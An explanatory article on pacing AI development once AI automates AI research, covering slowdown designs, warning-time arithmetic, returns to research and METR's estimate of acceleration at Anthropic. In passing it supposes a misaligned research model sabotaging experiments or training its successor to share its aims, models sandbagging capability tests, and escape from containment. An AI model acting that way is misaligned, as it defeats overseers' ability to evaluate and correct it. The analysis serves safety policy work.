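# Slowing AI development when AI begins to automate AI research

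## What does it mean to slow down when AI begins to do AI research?

Some researchers, companies and legislators want AI development to continue until AI systems do a substantial share of AI research, and then slow down. The slowdown might be a halt of a few months, a limit on the pace of development that lasts for years, or a rule about which models a company may use to build its next one. In each version, the aim is to keep enough time between the first signs that a system is dangerous and the point when nobody can contain it.

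The idea goes back at least to the early computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. It became a practical policy question in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, call the word "pacing" vague in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, and much of the related vocabulary is no more precise.

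### What AI research consists of

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit large amounts of data or score well on set tasks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI research" to mean the scientific and engineering work that makes such models more capable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into stages. Researchers come up with ideas and choose among them, design experiments by writing code and assembling datasets, run the experiments, and analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run spreads over many machines, and staff have to watch for failures and step in while it is running.

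*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of computing power, or compute: training new models, testing ideas in experiments, and running existing models as research workers. Running a finished model is called inference. Serving paying customers is also inference, so customers and researchers compete for the same chips. AI assistance adds research work, but as Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, it does not by itself add chips or data. Progress as a whole therefore speeds up by less than the researchers do, since someone who has ideas ten times faster still has to wait for the same machines to finish the same run.

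AI research can be automated to different degrees. Under partial automation, AI systems might write the code and run the experiments while people decide which questions deserve an experiment and which results to trust, a judgment researchers call "research taste". Under full automation, AI systems run the entire process. The difference matters for speed because the steps that have not sped up end up limiting the pace of the whole process, a rule known in computer science as Amdahl's law. This happened at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where human code review became a bottleneck once AI was producing much more code, according to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's *When AI builds itself*.

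Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the loop in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this loop can run through many AI agents, their human colleagues, automated tests and data centres, not just a single program rewriting its own code. Full automation doesn't guarantee runaway progress, because good ideas get harder to find and a shortage of compute or data can hold progress back. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do from research that AI actually does. People may keep doing work that machines could do equally well, because habits change slowly or because regulation limits automation. A slowdown aimed at AI research would deliberately widen this gap between what AI could do and what it does.

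### The time at stake

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It is contained if people can still restrict it to the machines and permissions they have given it, and can correct it or switch it off. Developers can study and repair a misaligned model as long as it is contained. If containment fails, the worst case is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which Gan (2026) treats as the catastrophe in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

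Warning time is the calendar time between the first detectable sign of dangerous misalignment and the point at which nobody could contain the system any longer. Some of this time passes before any repair begins, because somebody has to look for the sign, recognise it, persuade colleagues who have reasons to doubt it, and get a decision.

Speedup is the current pace of AI capability progress divided by its pace before AI contributed much to research. At a speedup of 2, progress that used to take a year takes six months, and warning time also halves if nothing else changes. The onset is the period when AI first speeds up progress substantially but cannot yet fully replace human researchers.

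### Why single out this moment

Slowing AI development at any time delays cures and other benefits, so advocates of slowing down when AI begins to do AI research need a reason to choose that period.

One reason is that human researchers, who are limited in number and need sleep, may stop limiting the pace. Chan and colleagues note that copies of an AI researcher could work in parallel around the clock for as long as there is compute to run them. In the fully automated case that Anthropic describes, the pace depends on compute and how efficiently it is used, while people mostly check results. Legislatures and regulators would not speed up to match. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the situation to people living through a century of technical change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

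Experts disagree about whether any of this will happen. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues report on, participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid acceleration or an early plateau, and it was hard to name evidence that would settle the question in advance. This uncertainty supports a conditional slowdown, which takes effect only if the acceleration comes, more than it supports slowing down regardless.

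Companies also use new models internally before releasing them to the public. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, put the interval at weeks to months. During this internal deployment, a new model can write code for its successor while outsiders know only the old model. If progress accelerates, the same interval will produce a larger gap in capability between the internal model and the public one.

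The most specific worry is about testing. Unlike the products engineers ordinarily test, a model that does AI research helps design its replacement, so a misaligned one could sabotage experiments or train the next model to share its aims. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, proposes ways to delay the point at which models can do this. Anthropic describes a version that requires no scheming, in which the rare faults of today's models compound over successive generations and people understand the models less and less. Meanwhile, reviewers would have more code and experiments to check each day, possibly with fewer colleagues.

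One reason not to slow down well before this point is that more capable models can do more useful safety work. The AI Futures Project therefore values a month gained late in the process more than a month gained early. But waiting for those later months risks missing the chance to slow down then.

### Four things a slowdown can restrict

A rule can restrict the training of a new model, its use for research, its release, or the level of capability it may reach. A company can obey a rule about one of these and continue with the others.

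| What the rule restricts | Example | What may continue | What an outsider has to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | No training run above a set amount of compute | Serving customers; research that needs only small runs | Where large amounts of compute go |
| Using a model for research | Only models of a certain age may assist AI research | Training and releasing newer models | Which models do research work inside the company |
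| Releasing a model | No public access before certain tests | Training and internal deployment | Whether the public can use the model |
| Capability level | No system beyond the level of top human experts | Everything below that level | Test results for internal models as well as public ones |

A limit on training is the most direct of these. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an international version in which states prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, monitor chips for violations, and restrict research that would undermine the threshold. Without the research restriction, developers could build more capable models while staying under the threshold, because better algorithms get the same capability out of less compute. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues on similar grounds that a durable halt would have to address compute, algorithms and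 data together. The AI Futures Project lists a blunter version as a stopgap, which would make companies use all their compute to serve customers. That rules out training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), but companies could stockpile training data for later and their staff would keep finding efficiency gains.

A limit on use would restrict which models can assist AI research without restricting training. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that only models that finished training some months ago, perhaps nine, should be allowed to assist. Each generation of models would wait a fixed time before contributing to the next, and the public may well get a model before the developer's own researchers can use it in their work. If AI contributes little to research, the rule would slow research little, so people who doubt that AI will accelerate research have less reason to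 object. Enforcement is harder, because auditors would have to decide whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. Companies could also use any sensible exemption, such as one for testing or safety work, to carry out research that should have waited.

Limits on release are the easiest to check but the weakest against the danger from automated AI research. They can protect the public from misuse of a new model, but they don't stop the developer from using it internally to build the next one. They may also widen the gap between the models a company has and the ones outsiders know about.

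*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) takes as a test case Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario that relies on a capability limit. In the scenario, the United States and China halt AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Such a limit is closer to the source of danger than a limit on the number of chips. But developers must at least partly train a model to learn what it can do, so a training run can overshoot the limit. They could also train a model to underperform on capability tests.

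Some proposals span these categories. Compute floors reserve a minimum share of a company's compute for purposes other than making models more capable. In the AI Futures Project's example, 70 percent goes to outside customers and 25 percent to published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities work. This slows all capabilities work without forbidding any of it. A risk ceiling would instead limit the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, as estimated by outside assessors, to something like 1 percent per company per month. Each company could then decide what to give up to stay under the limit.

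### Pause or pacing, alone or together

A pause stops some part of development, while pacing lets it continue at a limited speed. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to steer the pace and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, did not call for a stop. Paced development can still be faster than today's. If automation would otherwise speed up progress tenfold, a rule that limits the speedup to threefold still allows three years of progress at the former rate in one year. Fist and colleagues favour a similar approach, an "if-then" arrangement that sets thresholds in advance and, once research automation crosses one, moves people and compute from the riskiest work to safety research and to applications of existing models.

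Pauses have their own complication because chips keep arriving. According to Gan's paper on risk ceilings, if compute doubles every six months, a developer that starts a year late can repeat its planned research schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The developer could use the spare compute for safety research, but could also use it for a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends, a danger called compute overhang. A pause on training also leaves existing models in use, so any risk they carry continues.

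Either kind of slowdown can be unilateral or coordinated. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company acting alone controls only its own pace. If it stops while others continue, it may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Anthropic concedes that a single developer could pause immediately, but expects that the main effect would be to change which developer leads. A coordinated pause requires several developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify each other's compliance. They must also agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. A slowdown that one government imposes on every company in its territory falls somewhere between the two, because it binds domestic rivals but not foreign ones.

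A developer or country's lead is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival. As a first approximation, this is the longest it can delay alone before the rival overtakes it. The actual limit may be somewhat longer, because followers learn from leaders and have less left to learn from a halted leader as they catch up. For this reason, a follower six months behind in Gan's illustrative model of an agreement needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted.

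### Three tests

Any of these slowdowns has to pass three tests. The first is that outsiders must be able to verify it, since a promise that nobody can check gives a rival no reason to hold back. Anthropic observes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. How much outsiders need to see depends on the rule. Anyone can tell whether a model is on sale, but checking a waiting period requires access to a company's daily work.

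A slowdown must also survive competition. A developer that slows down gives up revenue and perhaps its lead. The temptation to defect grows as more developers comply, because one that continues in secret could take the lead.

A slowdown must also start early enough, while people still understand the research well enough to judge it and still have some warning time. This requirement may already be the pressing one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its own safety policy. Only months earlier, the signed statement *Pacing the Frontier*, as quoted in *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?*, said that the world still lacks the tools to pace the frontier as a whole.

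## How much warning time does automation remove, and how much can a delay restore?

The less time there would be without a slowdown, the more a slowdown is worth. A simple model gives a sense of how much time that is. Let G be the progress between the first sign of dangerous misalignment and the loss of containment, measured in years at the old pace, and let s be the speedup. Then:

warning time = G / s

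If the gap G between the first detectable sign of misalignment and the point when a system can no longer be contained would be two years without automation, warning time is 24 months at a speedup s of 1, 12 months at 2 and 2.4 months at 10. Researchers can at least try to measure s, but nobody knows G. Two years is only an illustration, and the true figure could be several years or a few weeks. G could even be negative, if a system became impossible to contain before anyone could tell that it was misaligned. In that case, a delay that began with the warning would begin too late. Better detection would increase G by revealing the first sign earlier, and stronger containment would increase it by keeping the system containable for longer. Both would add warning time without slowing AI development.

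The amount of warning people need depends on what they have to do with it. AI can speed up the research part of a repair, but not the meetings and votes. Suppose that at the old pace there would be 24 months of warning, and a repair would need twelve months of research, all of which AI accelerates, and three months of human decisions, which it doesn't. At a speedup of s, the repair takes 3 + 12/s months and the warning lasts 24/s months, so the repair fits only if s is 4 or less. At a speedup of 10, the repair takes 4.2 months, and the decisions alone take longer than the 2.4 months of warning. In practice the timing may be worse, because automated AI research would probably speed up work on capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's response, as Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

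### When each step speeds up the next

The speedup is unlikely to stay constant, because each new model can accelerate the work on its successor. Suppose the two years of progress come in four half-year steps, with speedups of 2, 4, 8 and 16. The steps take about 91, 46, 23 and 11 days, or 171 days in all. A company that spends the first 91 days debating whether the warning is real has only 80 days left before the other three quarters of the dangerous progress is complete.

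The table shows the effect of adding a waiting period to each step. It covers a 14-day wait, which resembles existing company practice, and a 90-day wait, the upper end of the 60 to 90 days in legislative proposals.

| Step | Speedup | Days without a wait | Days with a 14-day wait | Days with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year of progress | 2 | 91 | 105 | 181 |
| Second | 4 | 46 | 60 | 136 |
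| Third | 8 | 23 | 37 | 113 |
| Fourth | 16 | 11 | 25 | 101 |
| Total | | 171 | 227 | 531 |

Four 14-day waits add at most 56 days, and four 90-day waits add at most 360. These are upper bounds because the table leaves out the work researchers would do with the previous model during each wait. If that model gives half the speedup of the new one, 14 days of work with it equal seven with the new model. Each 14-day wait then delays the developer by only seven days, and the four together add 28 days instead of 56. On the same assumption, the 90-day waits add about 146 days instead of 360, partly because researchers using older models finish some of the later steps before the wait for the newest model ends.

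A fixed wait slows development only a little at first, but much more as research speeds up. In the table, a 14-day wait takes up 14 of the 105 days in the first step and 14 of the 25 days in the last. Once the research in a step takes less time than the wait, the wait mostly determines the pace, and speeding up the research gains the developer little. If all work stopped during the waits and each step still brought half a year of progress, a 90-day wait would limit the pace to about twice the old one, and a 14-day wait to about thirteen times, however capable the models became. Both limits would be looser if the developer kept working with older models during the waits.

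Ord explains more generally why this happens. He calls the length of one cycle of self-improvement the generation time, and shows that if it cannot fall below some minimum, capabilities cannot grow to infinity by a fixed date, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. They can still grow faster than exponentially if each generation brings a larger gain than the one before. A waiting period therefore limits how often gains can build on one another, but not how large each gain can be. A developer could respond by making fewer, larger jumps, which would be harder for safety staff to study. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times. A regulator would need these figures to know whether a given wait would slow anyone down.

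Training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), so long runs already work somewhat like a waiting period. The 23-day and 11-day steps in the example are therefore possible only if developers can make runs much shorter or avoid a full run at each step, perhaps by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training. It is unclear how much either method can shorten the steps.

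A cap on the speedup works differently. It keeps warning time from falling below G divided by the cap, however fast research could otherwise go. With a cap of 4, the last three steps take 46 days each and the total is 228 days, almost the same as the upper bound for the 14-day wait. With a cap of 2, the total is a year. Chan and colleagues include a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period among the options governments should consider.

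A speed limit requires somebody to measure capability progress accurately and soon enough to act on the result. Its effect also depends on the scale used. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A limit that allows the same number of points each year would permit very different progress on the two scales. A waiting period avoids this problem because it depends on dates, not capability scores.

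### Whether progress would keep accelerating

The doublings from 2 to 16 in the example are assumptions. Whether anything like them would happen depends on two opposing effects. Better AI provides more and better research labour, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares the two effects using a single number, r. The analysis starts when AI can do all AI research and holds hardware fixed, so all further progress must come from better software, meaning algorithms, data and training methods.

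The number r is how many times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research ever done on it doubles. Quality doubles when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when the researchers improve by an equivalent amount.

A toy example from the report shows how this works. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and the doubling after that takes a little over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so progress keeps speeding up. If the second doubling instead takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the two researchers need three months for the second, and four researchers need four and a half months for the third. Progress continues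 but keeps slowing down, which Forethought calls a fizzle.

Progress accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before (r above 1), and slows if it needs more than twice as much (r below 1). Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the last, which is 63 percent as long if r is 3 and 135 percent as long if r is 0.7.

An r below 1 would not make the situation safe. Forethought calculates that with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, AI software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. This is roughly comparable to current yearly progress from software and hardware together, but it would start from systems that can already replace human researchers. With an r of 0.9 and a first doubling that takes three days, the first year would bring about five years of progress at today's rate. Warning time depends on how fast progress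 is during the dangerous stretch, and progress that is slowing down can still be fast for long enough to use it up. Ord similarly notes that a constant tenfold speedup would bring ten years of progress at the earlier rate every year, without any explosion.

Estimates of r compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The best early evidence Forethought collected is a study of image recognition from 2012 to 2022 by the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers publishing in the field. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for four less closely related areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought then raised its own estimate to account for improvements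 made after a model's initial training and for entirely new capabilities, and reached a best guess of about 1 to 4. Each of those adjustments could be as large as a factor of two, and they rest more on judgment than on data. Without them, most of the estimates are close enough to 1 that modest errors could move them to the other side of it.

Newer estimates have not settled the matter. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but in two of them the 90 percent interval extends below 1. Chan and colleagues then use the central estimates to calculate how much progress would speed up after full automation if r held steady and nothing else slowed it. They start with training efficiency doubling every four and a half months, roughly the recent rate. Each doubling would raise the pace by about 31 percent, so the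 next would take about 76 percent as long. After nearly nine doublings, or about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

In the same calculation, a later warning leaves much less time. Let G be two years of progress at today's pace. If the first sign of misalignment appears just as full automation begins, that progress takes about 14 months. If the sign appears when the pace has already reached ten times today's, the same progress takes about six weeks, because the pace is still increasing.

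The true r may be lower than these estimates. The data come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from that growth. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, also help mainly at large scale. But r could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after initial training, and a more capable researcher may accomplish more than any number of mediocre ones. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

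The case for acceleration also depends heavily on AI supplying the labour. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it speeds up even though human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed. Historical estimates suggest that better algorithms alone would not be enough, because discoveries do not make further discoveries easy enough for the same number of people. Progress would need additional feedback, such as algorithms that produce better AI researchers. In a note on the same work, two of these researchers from METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, say they are least certain about how much an increase in capability would speed up the discovery of algorithms. They describe their estimates as very loose and find no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

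### Whether computing power would hold research back

The most serious objection to the r model is that chips for experiments would run short. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, provided that expert-level AI needs about as much computing power as current models do. If the amount of hardware stays fixed, all these AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and r could fall well below the historical estimates.

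Forethought accepts that fixed hardware might lower r significantly, but gives several reasons why progress could continue. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labour could also find bugs before an experiment starts, choose the most informative experiments and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. Research could also move to areas that need few chips, such as the tools and instructions used with a finished model.

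The first of these replies holds only if useful experiments can stay small while frontier models grow. If researchers instead learn little unless they test ideas at close to the size of the largest models, more efficient algorithms don't let a developer run more experiments at the frontier. They reduce the computing power an experiment of a given size needs, but they also allow larger frontier models. The disagreement about computing power is largely about whether useful experiments must grow with frontier models.

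*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so if companies can easily substitute one for the other, they should have shifted strongly towards computing power. Whitfill and Wu measure this with an elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means that the two can largely replace each other, and 0 means that research needs them in fixed proportions.

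Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily researchers can substitute for computing power depends on how they measure computing power. When they used total research computing power, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would leave room for an explosion driven by software alone. When they used the number of experiments a company could run at close to frontier size, the estimate was about zero. In that case, adding researchers without adding large experiments achieves nothing, and a software explosion is implausible.

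Neither result is strong evidence. The analysis has only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research computing power. The authors assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second version because it fixes the number of frontier experiments that each company could run, and the authors warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The first version is also doubtful, because if it were correct, accounting for the size of frontier models should have made little difference, and it made an enormous one. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and say that more data are needed.

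Hardware would not stay fixed forever, either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback from other sectors, where better technology and higher output help pay for further research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research combined with only 5 percent automation in other sectors leads to runaway growth within six years. That would matter greatly in the long run, but six years is much longer than the warning times in the examples above. A chip shortage could still limit the speedup during the months a developer spent trying to repair a misaligned model.

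The amount of computing power that experiments need also affects which kind of slowdown would work. If they need a lot, automation speeds up research less, which leaves more warning time, and a government can slow research further by limiting chips. If they need little, progress is faster and limits on chips have less effect. Chip limits would therefore be weakest when a slowdown was most urgent, which is an argument for also placing some limit on the use of new models in research.

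### What AI researchers expect

Because there is so little data, the views of AI researchers carry some weight. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so previously, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because it would speed up all the others. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

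Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. Participants disagreed much more about how far this self-improvement would go. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Participants raised technical reasons to doubt explosive growth in 16 interviews and mentioned computing power as a possible limit in 11. Some of those who mentioned computing power thought engineers could overcome the limit, while others thought it might prevent an explosion altogether. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought generating ideas would be easy and the difficulty would be recognising the good ones.

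Neither group is clearly better placed to judge. Company researchers have watched capabilities improve firsthand and have seen earlier objections fail. But they also chose to join organisations that are built around rapid progress and have investors to impress. Academics have less to gain from bold forecasts, but some told the interviewers that taking an intelligence explosion seriously could damage a person's reputation.

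The sample was small and not random. The team invited 182 people and 25 agreed to take part, ten of whom came through personal networks and recommendations. The interviews are also more than a year old. Participants said that systems at the time could do software tasks lasting an hour or two. By September 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, the best systems were completing AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds.

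The participants were split over red lines, meaning thresholds that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. A former employee of a frontier company called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters saw practical problems. One researcher pointed out that the more concrete a threshold becomes, the less closely it tracks the danger, and the same problem would affect any cap on the speedup. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance. Another worried that a line could be set so early that it blocked useful work, or too late to be of any use.

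Almost all of them favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far research automation has gone and more outside knowledge of the models that companies use internally. In the arithmetic above, transparency could increase G, because more people could notice the first sign. It would change s only if somebody used the information to slow down.

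## Has the onset arrived, and can it be detected in time?

The calculations so far have assumed a value for the speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now provides an outside estimate for one leading developer. It puts the speedup at about 2, which would already halve warning time. METR is fairly confident that Anthropic has accelerated, less confident about how much, and least confident about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

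### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks between mid-August and late October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and analysed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that they worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

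Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A speedup near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In the earlier example with a two-year gap, the warning time would be about 18 months at a speedup of 1.3 and eight months at a speedup of 3.

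Most of the public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). A single benchmark measures several years of progress poorly, because early models fail nearly all of its tasks and later ones pass nearly all of them. Epoch AI therefore designed the index to combine many benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. METR plotted the AECI scores against dates and compared the slope before October 2025 with the slope afterwards.

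In the main analysis, the later slope is 1.9 times the earlier one, so a year in the later period brought roughly as much progress as two years in the earlier period. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index has no natural unit, so the estimate also depends on an assumption about how much harder it is to go from 80 to 90 percent on one benchmark than from 40 to 50 percent on another. Other reasonable assumptions about how difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

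The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR's two possible explanations, as reported in Bot Mutiny, are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast.

A single jump can also make a trend look steeper. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger model family than its previous top models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump at that point with no lasting change of pace. The newer unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments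 on the forum LessWrong, replotted the graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. A steeper slope would shorten future warnings more than a jump would, because it keeps closing the remaining gap faster, while a jump closes part of it only once.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR could measure the acceleration by comparing Anthropic's current pace of progress with its earlier pace. But to measure how much of it was due to AI, METR would have needed to know how fast Anthropic would have progressed with the same people, chips and ideas but no AI assistance.

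METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone made the pace about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 percent of a 90 percent increase is 72 percent. METR calls its guess substantially uncertain, and Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

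Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Growth in compute for experiments could also explain some of the acceleration, and METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips for experiments. Counting that growth separately brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour supplies 55 percent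 of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so AI's share is 55 percent of METR's 80 percent, or 44 percent.

The choice of how to slow development depends on how much of the gain comes from extra chips and how much from AI labour. This holds even if one could argue that AI caused the chips' share too, because the extra chips were worth buying only once AI could use them. If experiments on those chips supply nearly half of the gain, a cap on research compute would remove a good part of the acceleration even if the company's models kept improving. If AI labour supplies almost all of it, a rule about which models may assist research would slow development more.

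Progress may also have become easier for reasons unrelated to the amount of research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives the example of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. Davidson points out that anyone who accepts the acceleration but doubts that AI contributed much to it must conclude that research effort now produces more progress than expected. That would still be a concern, because AI labour would get the same high returns once it arrived.

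### How much faster researchers would have to work

A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger increase in the speed of researchers. Cotra works out how much larger in three steps.

The first step converts a speedup in overall progress into a speedup in software progress. Overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by how efficiently software uses it, so the two growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute half of all progress. If progress doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must contribute 1.5 times the old total, which is three times its previous contribution. If compute used to contribute only a third, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

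To convert software progress into labour, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that software progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, Cotra accounts for researchers using up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster. Before AI, growth in staff and compute roughly made up for ideas getting harder to find. At the new pace, ideas get harder to find more quickly while staff numbers grow about as slowly as before, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to hold that pace. This brings Cotra's estimate of the labour uplift needed today to about 10. For example, if several months of faster progress have made each improvement 30 percent harder to find than it would otherwise be, research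 output must be 1.3 times higher. Labour must then be 1.3 squared, or about 1.7, times higher, which turns an uplift of 6 into about 10.

An uplift of 10 in this sense means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day, including the thinking, reading and talking. This is a larger gain than having ten times the staff, because ten people can't get through ten days of one person's project in a day. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people.

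The result is very sensitive to the speedup used at the start of the calculation. The table assumes that compute and software contributed equally in the past, and it doesn't adjust for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall speedup due to AI | Software speedup needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR would not have found any of these speedups surprising, yet the largest labour uplift is almost ten times the smallest. So "about 10" is better read as the middle of a wide range than as a measurement.

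The link between labour and software progress is the weakest part of the derivation. Small changes to the exponents have little effect on the result. With Tadepalli's 0.55 for labour, a software speedup of 2 to 3 needs an uplift of 3.5 to 7.4 instead of 4 to 9. A stronger dependence on compute would matter far more. If labour and compute mattered equally but had an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double the rate of software progress while compute stayed on its old path.

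METR's result also bears on the dispute over whether a shortage of compute will hold research back. Davidson argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace without faster growth in compute, which rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck view. One such version would be Whitfill and Wu's estimate that labour's ability to replace near-frontier experiments is about zero. Davidson still thinks a bottleneck could appear somewhat later, and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR itself found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

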